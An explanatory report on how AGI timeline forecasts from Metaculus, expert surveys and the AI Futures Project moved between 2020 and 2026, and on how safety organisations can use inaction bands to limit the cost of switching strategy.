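# The volatility of AGI timeline forecasts and what it means for changing strategy

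## What are AGI timeline forecasts and inaction bands?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline forecast estimates when some defined version of it will arrive. Organisations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, plan around these forecasts. A safety organisation may have one plan that suits AGI within a few years and another that suits AGI in a few decades, but changing plans is expensive and the forecasts keep moving. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the average expected wait on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from 50 years to five within four years. The expected wait has since risen and fallen again. An organisation that follows every movement will keep paying to reverse its plans, while one that ignores them may still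 be working on a long-term project, such as a student programme, when AGI arrives.

The plans can differ a lot. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, governments have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement exists. Detailed plans that use safety techniques available now are most valuable in that world. Outreach to school and college students is much more valuable in the later two, as is support for candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach an influential one. In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), simeon_c drew the line at 2030, giving an 85% chance that AGI before then would come from an organisation already trying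 to build it and an 80% chance that some governments would have joined the race if AGI came later.

Some work is useful whether AGI arrives soon or late. Forethought points out that researchers who come together for an urgent project can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. In *Enough about AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that anyone who changes strategy with every new model has chosen the wrong strategy, and should pick one that works at any speed of progress, such as campaigning for a pause. The forecast matters much less to an organisation that has such a strategy and is good at it. But some long-term work suffers if it is delayed, and a small organisation can't fund both a crash programme and a ten-year training scheme from the same salary budget.

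### A forecast is a distribution

A timeline forecast, properly stated, is a probability distribution over arrival dates. Three dates usually summarise it: the forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival before the lower quartile, 50% before the median and 75% before the upper quartile. For example, Metaculus question 5121 is about when the first "general" AI system will arrive (the "strong question", since its tests are harder than those of a sister question and include robotics). In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of March 2028, a median of November 2030 and an upper quartile of October 2036. The median was a little over two and a half years after the lower quartile, while the upper quartile was almost six years after the median.

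This long right tail is typical because AGI can arrive arbitrarily late but can't arrive in the past. Modellers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also project that growth in computing power and research labour will slow over time, so uncertainty about the remaining work spreads over more calendar years.

A median leaves out most of a forecast's uncertainty. For example, *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of early 2026, his median was 2030. The single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance on either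 side.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who hears "2030" and prepares only for the next term covers the most likely of the four periods but ignores a 65% chance that AGI arrives in another. "Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2030" is therefore a poor summary of what he believes. Ord, whose own median is 2038, argues that planners should hold a distribution about this broad.

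Because these forecasts are so broad, forecasters disagree less than their medians suggest. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace people in 99% of the remote jobs that existed at the time. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves overlapped heavily and had the same shape, stretched by different amounts.

### Where the forecasts come from

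Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine volunteers' predictions into an aggregate forecast. Almost 2,000 people have forecast on the strong question. 80,000 Hours considers that question's definition of AGI too strict in one respect, since robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and too lax in another, since a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Expert surveys ask a chosen group the same question at one moment. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked thousands of published AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A newer survey panel, LEAP, counts AI as AGI when it outperforms professionals in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027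 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, reports that the panel's median forecast in 2026 was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, conditions that median on AGI arriving before 2100.

Individual modellers build a forecast from measured trends and their own judgement, and revise it when either changes. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An AI counts as an automated coder when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

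That is a much narrower achievement than beating professionals at nearly all desk work, and this accounts for an unknown part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. Definitions matter even within one website. In October 2026, Metaculus question 3479, on the first "weakly general" AI system (the "weak question"), had a median of September 2027, three years earlier than the strong question's. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks "time until what?" of every timeline, and lists possible answers that run from a particular capability to the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Some forecasts don't define AGI at all, and no organisation should set a trigger on one of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, for example, predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition, and Lee reasonably asks how anyone will grade that a year later.

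### Median date, years remaining and the chance by a fixed year

Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, they quote the same distribution in several ways. They may give the median date, the number of years from the forecast to that date, or the probability that AGI arrives before a stated year. These measures can move in different directions. Between February 2025 and late October 2026, the median on Metaculus' strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), moved from 4 April 2030 to 8 November 2030, while the years remaining fell from about five to about four.

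| Strong question | February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | April 2030 | November 2030 |
| Years remaining | just over 5 | about 4 |
| Chance of arrival by April 2030 | 50% | about 44% |

(The 44% comes from drawing a straight line between the lower quartile and the median of October 2026, so it is approximate.)

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the median forecast date for AGI moved seven months later, but the time remaining until that date fell by about a year. The time remaining matters more to an organisation with a project that takes four and a half years. Such a project would have finished before the median date if it began in February 2025, but would finish after the later median date if it began in October 2026. Comparing only these two forecasts also misses the movement between them. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the forecasters' 50% point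 was 2033.

Part of the difference comes from the passage of time alone. Each year that passes without AGI rules out some early dates and shifts their probability to later ones. If forecasters learn nothing else, the median date moves later and the chance of arrival by any fixed year falls. The number of years remaining, however, shrinks unless the median date moves later by a full year every year. If the median stays at 2034, nine years remain in 2025 and five in 2029.

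Forecasters often use fixed-date probabilities when they think the date is close. Inc. Russia reported in late 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. That November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development. A fixed-date probability suits an organisation with a deadline, because it gives the chance that AGI will arrive before then. It doesn't indicate when to expect AGI if the date passes without it.

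### Switching costs and the inaction band

The switching cost is the money, time, staff and work an organisation loses by changing strategy. An inaction band is the range of forecast values within which the organisation keeps its present strategy, whichever that is.

Suppose a group has two plans. Under its short-timeline plan, it writes safety procedures that AI companies could adopt this year. Under its long-timeline plan, it trains students and gets to know junior politicians. Switching in either direction uses up three months of the group's work. Every six months, the group checks how many years remain until AGI on one chosen forecast, and it is considering two rules for when to switch. Under the simple rule, it follows the short plan when the forecast is below seven years and the long plan when it is above seven. Under the band rule, it switches to the short plan only when the forecast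 falls below five years, and switches back only when the forecast rises above nine. The group begins on the long plan.

| Reading | Years remaining | Plan with one line at 7 | Plan with a band from 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | long | long |
| 2 | 8 | long | long |
| 3 | 6 | short | long |
| 4 | 8 | long | long |
| 5 | 6 | short | long |
| 6 | 4 | short | short |
| 7 | 6 | short | short |
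| 8 | 8 | long | short |
| 9 | 10 | long | long |

With one line, the group switches plans four times in four years and loses a year of work, compared with two switches and six months lost with the band. When the forecast is six years remaining, the group using the band is on the long plan at readings 3 and 5 but on the short plan at reading 7, because inside the band it keeps whichever plan it was already following.

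A band can also delay a change that is needed. The group with one line first took up its short plan at reading 3, while the band group waited until reading 6, a year and a half later. If the drop at reading 3 had been the start of a lasting fall, the band group would have lost eighteen months of urgent work. The band looks good in this example because the invented readings happen to bounce up and down.

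Economists worked out the logic of such bands for firms. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves randomly. The best policy has two trigger prices. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost by some margin, and it leaves only when the price falls below its running cost by more than the interest on the exit cost. Between the triggers, an idle firm stays idle and an active one stays active, which economists call hysteresis. In practice, according to Dixit (1992) in *Investment and Hysteresis*, firms hold off investing until prices are well above long-run average cost, and they sit through long periods of losses before they close. The gap between the triggers is substantial even when entry and exit costs are small, and *Irreversible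 Investment, Uncertainty and Hysteresis* stresses that its width depends heavily on how uncertain the future is.

A safety organisation is in a harder position than Dixit's firm for two reasons. First, the firm observes the actual price, and its inaction band arises only because that price may move back. The organisation observes a forecast, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Second, a firm that enters late loses some profit, while an organisation that adopts its short-timeline plan late may do so after AGI has arrived, when the plan is useless.

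The width of the band depends first on how much of the forecast's volatility is real, meaning that it reflects new evidence about the arrival date. The rest is noise, such as the change in a forecast when different people take part. The more noise there is, the further a forecast should have to move before anyone acts on it. Telling the two apart is hard even when the cause looks obvious. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 mainly because of one report by METR, which measures AI capabilities, on how fast progress had become at the AI company Anthropic. thezvi agreed with the direction but complained that many people were only now making updates they should have made months before. If he is right, the evidence was real, but the date of the jump depended partly on when forecasters got round to updating.

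The right band also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A group that switches on a false alarm has to switch twice, once in each direction, and loses whatever the abandoned plan would have produced in the meantime. A group that switches too late keeps its current work intact but has little to offer when it matters. The band should be wider when switching is expensive or disruptive and narrower when delay is harmful, though not equally at both edges. If being late for early AGI is much worse than being hasty, the group in the example should take up its short plan at six or seven years remaining rather than five, and need not move the upper edge at all.

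## How far have forecasting platforms' AGI dates moved since 2020?

The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved by decades between 2020 and 2023. Since the start of 2025 it has moved by three or four years in each direction. In late October 2026 the strong question's median date was about four years away, the shortest gap in any of its readings below. The readings are snapshots from stored copies of Metaculus pages or from people who wrote the figure down at the time, so the true highs and lows may lie between them.

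### 2020 to 2023

Anthony (2020) posed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to Metaculus forecasters in January 2020. A question about strong general AI followed in August.

The weak question started with a median of 2050 and about 20 forecasters, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news report from spring 2023. By August 2020 the median was 2032, and by October 2021 it had gone back up to 2047. Those last two figures come from one reader's comment under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a forum post by Leong (2022). A second commenter supports the 2032 figure, giving it for November 2020, but no one there confirms 2047.

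These dates fit only the weak question, although Leong wrote simply of "the first AGI", which could be mistaken for the strong one. Leong reported a fall of six years to 2036, so the median had been about 2042. The Decoder gives October 2042 for the weak question at roughly that time, and mid-2057 for the strong one.

Leong's post is dated 12 April 2022, and this quick drop is the only one that year whose month is clear. One commenter counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month before, and another noticed that about 60 had joined within a few days.

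The next falls were bigger, but their dates are much less certain. An undated forum discussion, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, gives a strong median of 2038, eleven years after the weak one, which implies a weak median of 2027. That reading must come after April 2022, when the weak median was still 2036. It probably comes before 24 March 2023, when Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, put weak AGI a little over two years away and strong AGI about ten. So within about eleven months, the weak median fell nine years to 2027 and the strong median fell nineteen years to 2038. These sources don't show whether either fall took a week or half a year.

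That spring The Decoder reported median dates of January 2026 for the weak question and October 2031 for the strong one. Over about twelve months, the medians had moved earlier by 17 and 26 years, respectively.

One reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the strong question's medians up to March 2023 and fitted a straight line, which showed the median date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. With only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year, and extending that line put AGI at 31 October 2023. The median had drifted later through 2021 before it reversed, although the points were too scattered for readers to agree on the month of the reversal. Because the rate triples when the starting date changes, it is a poor summary of this series and a worse basis for extrapolation.

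The weak question's readings are below. Where a source gives only a year, the years remaining run to the middle of that year.

| Weak question read | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | about 20 | 30 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | – | 12 | comment under Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | 26 | comment under Leong |
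| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | – | – | about 20 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | 354 | 14 | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | 747 | 2.8 | The Decoder |
| Undated | 12 November 2027 | December 2025 – June 2032 | 1,516 | – | Metaculus |
| Undated | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 – March 2032 | 1,523 | – | Metaculus |
| Undated | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 – October 2029 | 1,554 | – | Metaculus |
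| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 | 1,663 | 1.8 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 – June 2030 | 1,674 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | about 1,700 | 2.0 | Anthony's Metaculus page |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | about 1,700 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | about 1,800 | 0.9 | Metaculus |

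After spring 2023, the weak median rose by almost two years, to late 2027, before falling again to December 2026. Since mid-2025 it has stayed within a fourteen-month range.

### Putting the stored copies in order

Most readings from late 2024 onward come from archived copies of Metaculus pages. An archive can store a page that is already out of date, so a reading may be older than its archive date.

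One copy of the strong question has a storage date in November 2025 and shows a Metaculus median of 29 November 2031 from 1,421 forecasters. The copy is at least eleven months older than its storage date, because a Metaculus copy stored on 22 December 2024 already shows 1,437 forecasters, and the count was about 1,800 by the end of October 2025. Anyone who trusted the November 2025 date would wrongly conclude that the median fell by a year and a half within weeks and then rose by two years before the end of January.

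Forecaster counts also help reconcile two different dates for the strong median in early 2025. Wiblin (2026), in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, puts it at July 2031 at the start of the year, while the Metaculus copy of 22 February 2025 has April 2030. The December copy has a median of 1 January 2032 with 1,437 forecasters, and the February copy has 1,499 forecasters. The median probably passed through July 2031 as it fell by 21 months in about two months (or somewhat longer, if the December copy was out of date). The weak median dropped by more than ten months between its copies with 1,523 and 1,554 forecasters, probably around the same time.

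Metaculus now rounds large counts to the nearest hundred, so the number of comments is a better check on the dates of the 2026 copies. The strong question had 650 comments in March, 654 on 20 June and 670 in late October, which is consistent with those dates.

### 2025 and 2026

Wiblin reports that the strong median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by 29 January 2026, when he recorded the episode. He calls this a two-and-a-half-year extension, though it is two years and four months, and thinks it fairly reflects the mood in the AI industry.

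But measuring from July 2031 misses the low point of April 2030, which the median reached in February 2025. From there, it rose by three years and seven months in under a year. 80,000 Hours has a similar problem. Its review gives a two-year rise in the forecasters' 50% date over the year to February 2026, but the dates on the stored pages for those two Februaries are three years apart. An organisation that checked the forecast once a year would have recorded quite different changes depending on whether it checked in the first week of January or the last week of February.

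The median then reversed direction again. Dated copies of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, show the median at April 2033 on 26 February 2026, September 2032 on 15 March and August 2032 on 20 March. The first shift moved the median seven months earlier in 17 days, with no new comments on the question. By 20 June the median had moved later again, to February 2033.

The largest fall of the year came after that. By 26 October the median was 8 November 2030, 27 months earlier than in June.

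| Strong question read | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – | – | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | – | – | 35 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | – | 8.5 | The Decoder |
| Before 22 December 2024 | 29 November 2031 | June 2027 – April 2042 | 1,421 | – | Metaculus |
| By 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 | 1,437 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
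| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | – | 6.5 | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 1,499 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | about 1,800 | 7.6 | Anthony's Metaculus page |
| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – | 7.8 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – | about 1,800 | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | – | about 1,800 | 6.4 | Longterm Wiki |
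| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 | about 1,900 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 | about 1,900 | 4.0 | Metaculus |

The median moved a net seven months between February 2025 and October 2026. The moves between the readings in the table add up to more than seven and a half years, but most of them cancelled out. The true total is higher because the table omits fluctuations between readings.

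Between February and October 2025, the strong question's lower quartile moved two years later, its median a little over three and its upper quartile about seven. These shifts were much more similar in proportion to the time remaining. The times to the median and upper quartile both grew by a factor of about 1.5, and the time to the lower quartile by about 1.8. Between June and October 2026, all three shrank, by factors of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.9. Both swings therefore stretched or squeezed the whole forecast, which resembles Ord's finding that individual forecasters' curves differ mainly by how far each is stretched. This pattern is rough, since it rests on only two comparisons, but it is a reason to measure movement in proportions as well as in years.

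### Probability on dates that have already passed

The latest aggregate forecast on the weak question needs correcting before use, because it put more than a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Its lower quartile on 26 October 2026 was 23 September 2026, yet the question was still open.

If we draw straight lines between the quartiles, about 27% of the probability falls in the past. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system already qualifies and expect Metaculus to settle the question with a past date. Others may have made a forecast long ago and never returned to it. The displayed median doesn't distinguish between these two groups. If no existing system qualifies, removing the probability in the past and rescaling the rest moves the median from September 2027 to about November 2028, which leaves two years instead of 0.9.

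An organisation with a one-year trigger on this question would have acted in October 2026, possibly because of forecasts that nobody had updated. The strong question's lower quartile was still seventeen months away, so old forecasts could not have distorted its median as much.

### Checks from outside Metaculus

A prediction market would be a useful check, because traders who leave an outdated price standing can lose money to those who correct it. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market that copies the strong Metaculus question and settles by the same criteria. Its expected date was early 2036 in April 2025. That date was exactly the same in December 2025 and had moved by only about four months by April 2026.

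This market can't be used to judge whether the Metaculus swings were noise. It had only 23 traders, and its expected date was the same to the second decimal place after eight months, which suggests that hardly anyone was trading. Its level also isn't comparable with a Metaculus median, because an expected date is an average, and the long right tail of a timeline forecast pulls the average later than the median.

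FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, provides a better check on the direction of change. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts by prominent researchers alongside the Metaculus community's. The Metaculus community and several of the researchers moved their forecasts later during 2025. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they read the same news and each other's forecasts, but it makes it unlikely that a quirk of the Metaculus website produced both shifts.

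### Three measures of the swings

A swing's size depends on whether it is measured by the change in the median date, the change in years remaining, or the proportional change in years remaining from the swing's start to its end.

The table below gives proportional changes as factors, so that halving and doubling count as equal moves. As percentages, a fall from ten years to five would be 50%, but a rise from five back to ten would be 100%. The factors use exact dates where those are available.

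| Swing | Change in median date | Years remaining | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, early 2020 to August 2020 | 18 years earlier | 30 → 12 | divided by 2.5 |
| Weak, August 2020 to October 2021 | 15 years later | 12 → 26 | multiplied by 2.2 |
| Weak, October 2021 to spring 2023 | about 21 years earlier | 26 → 2.8 | divided by 9 |
| Strong, spring 2022 to spring 2023 | 26 years earlier | 35 → 8.5 | divided by 4.1 |
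| Strong, February 2025 to January 2026 | 3.6 years later | 5.1 → 7.8 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| Strong, January to October 2026 | 3.0 years earlier | 7.8 → 4.0 | divided by 1.9 |
| Weak, August 2025 to June 2026 | 1.2 years later | 1.6 → 2.0 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| Weak, June to October 2026 | 0.8 years earlier | 2.0 → 0.9 | divided by 2.4 |

The recent swings are small on the first two measures. The strong median moved about 26 years in the year to spring 2023, and each of its two moves since early 2025 was at most about a seventh of that. The comparison is almost the same when measured in years remaining.

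The gap between the two falls is much narrower in proportional terms. The strong question's years remaining halved twice between spring 2022 and spring 2023, from 35 to 8.5, and halved once more between January and October 2026. By this measure, the 2026 fall is about half the size of the 2022–23 fall, and it took nine months rather than twelve.

For the weak question, the 2026 fall is slightly larger in proportion than the fifteen-year lengthening in 2020 and 2021. That result deserves little trust because the forecast puts some probability on dates that have already passed. It also illustrates a general weakness of the proportional measure, which becomes more volatile as the years remaining approach zero. A six-month delay is a 50% change when a forecast has one year to run, but less than 2% when it has thirty.

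Even so, the proportional measure is probably the most useful of the three for planning. A move from 2057 to 2050 changes almost nothing an organisation would do this year, while a move from 2033 to 2030 can determine whether a four-year project finishes in time.

The example group from the previous section shows that the size of a swing in calendar years can matter little. If the group had followed the strong question, with one line at seven years remaining, the 26-year fall of 2022–2023 would not have changed its plan, because the forecast was still above the line at 8.5 years. The much smaller swings since 2025 would have moved it to the long plan by October 2025 and back to the short one by March 2026, and it would have lost six months' work. With the band from five to nine years, a group that began 2025 on the long plan would have stayed on it until the October 2026 reading of 4.0. But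 it would have nearly switched in February 2025, when the forecast was 5.1 years, about six weeks above the lower edge.

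## How far have expert surveys and individual forecasters moved?

Surveys of AI researchers have moved less than Metaculus, and always towards earlier dates. The researchers' median for HLMI came 19 years closer between 2016 and the end of 2024. Individual forecasters have behaved more like Metaculus. Several moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project brought their dates forward again, mostly because of a report published five days before.

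### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led the same survey of people who recently published at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with researchers who had published at the same two conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions but drew on six venues, so the change in respondents may explain part of that year's shift. The medians below and the details of the latest survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

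| Survey run | Who answered | HLMI median | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at two conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | about 700 authors at two conferences | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six venues | 2042 | 18 |

Researchers' median date for AGI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the number of years remaining fell mostly because time passed. Two other surveys from that period gave similar medians of 2060 and 2068. The researchers' median then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

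Grace also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, and researchers give much later dates for that than for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date for every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. It
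 puts the fall in the HLMI median between the same surveys at 13 years, which implies a 2022 HLMI median of 2060. Portfolio gives 2098 as the median for every occupation in the 2024 survey.

In calendar years, the first of those falls was about four times as large as the fall for HLMI, but the two were almost the same size as a proportion of the time remaining. The wait for each milestone shrank by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 from 2022 to 2023, and by about 1.3 from 2023 to 2024. Researchers seem to have shortened both waits by a similar factor, much as Metaculus forecasters stretched and squeezed their whole distribution in 2025 and 2026.

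The December 2024 figure needs some care because the survey had a response rate of 10%, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations. Grace's team then removed people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, including more of them would have given an earlier median.

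The 2042 figure was also 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Early that year, Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047, from October 2023, as the latest large survey result. Between the survey and its publication, the median for Metaculus's strong question changed direction at least twice, and the survey can't show whether AI researchers' views did the same. A planner who read the figure on publication was seeing opinions from before those reversals. By then 2042 was about 16 years away, down from 18 when the researchers answered.

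### Superforecasters and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of them forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions from many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

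*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a superforecaster median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and just nine of the experts specialised in AI.

These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, when the Metaculus medians were 2028 on the weak question and 2040 on the strong one. The tournament's tests were harder than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's, so the superforecasters' dates were at least twenty years later than those of Metaculus forecasters on a comparable definition.

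The Metaculus reading from that day also shows that ChatGPT can explain at most the later part of the strong question's 26-year fall between spring 2022 and spring 2023. About 17 years of that fall had happened by the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fall was more even in proportional terms, since the time remaining until the forecast date roughly halved before the end of October and halved again afterwards.

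In 2026, the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 tournament, and the experts' is four years later. But different people answered, and LEAP's question is about AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, a much harder test than the tournament's four. The experts' later date therefore doesn't show that they have become more sceptical.

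The comparison is even harder because a median that assumes AGI will arrive is earlier than one that doesn't. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median of 2050 if it does, gives only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, so their unconditional median is later. The superforecasters' timelines have probably shortened since 2022, because they gave an earlier date for a harder test, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

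Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an unusually good record, revised its forecasts much sooner after ChatGPT's release. Hadshar reports that on 21 January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the first two gives a median of about 2042. The group defined AGI as a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a highly able person with access to experts. 80,000 Hours gives the group's figure for 2030 as about 28% and says its 2023 forecasts were considerably earlier than its 2022 ones, but doesn't give the 2022 figures.

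Two groups of proven forecasters gave medians about 18 years apart within three months. They used different definitions, and ChatGPT came out in between, but the choice of forecasters probably matters too. Samotsvety's members had engaged much more deeply with AI than the other group, and 80,000 Hours suspects that people interested in AI are more inclined to expect AGI soon.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

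Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland restate their forecasts every few months and usually explain what changed. Both moved their forecasts later during 2025. When the project published a new model around the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They have moved their forecasts earlier each time since.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Years remaining | Lifland's median | Years remaining |
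|---|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | late 2029 | 3.9 | early 2032 | 6.1 |
| 2 April 2026 | mid-2028 | 2.2 | mid-2030 | 4.2 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | 1.2 | January 2030 | 3.4 |

The January model relied on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The project estimated how quickly the time horizon was doubling and how long it would have to be for a company to do without human programmers.

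In 2025, a forecaster who had expected a very large jump in AI progress had reason to move their AGI forecast later, even though progress sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that AI would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, but it didn't. The length of task AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress was faster but there had been no very large jump.

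In April 2026 the AI Futures Project switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, added three recent models to the data, and shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because he was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

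That last change was a judgement about the capability required, not a measurement of how fast AI is progressing. Growing from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the new requirement accounts for about six months of a revision of roughly a year and a half. Lifland's forecast moved about as far, and the project lists no such change for him, so new data and a faster assumed trend were enough to produce a shift of that size.

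In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because they doubted that any particular time horizon marks the arrival of an automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

The simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was currently 2, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

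The forecast depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, and small disagreements about their current values can move its date by more than two years. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself thinks is biased downwards. With that uplift and the five-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030.

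Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in August that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter, and the dates had moved earlier by about half a year. But the time left until Kokotajlo's median date had almost halved since April, as the table shows, partly because four and a half months had passed. An organisation starting an eighteen-month project could have expected in April to finish before his median date, but not in August.

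The November revision was larger and had a different cause. On 5 November METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

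They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier in three months. The group also gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, up from the 27% that Kokotajlo gave early in 2026 for similar AI by 2028.

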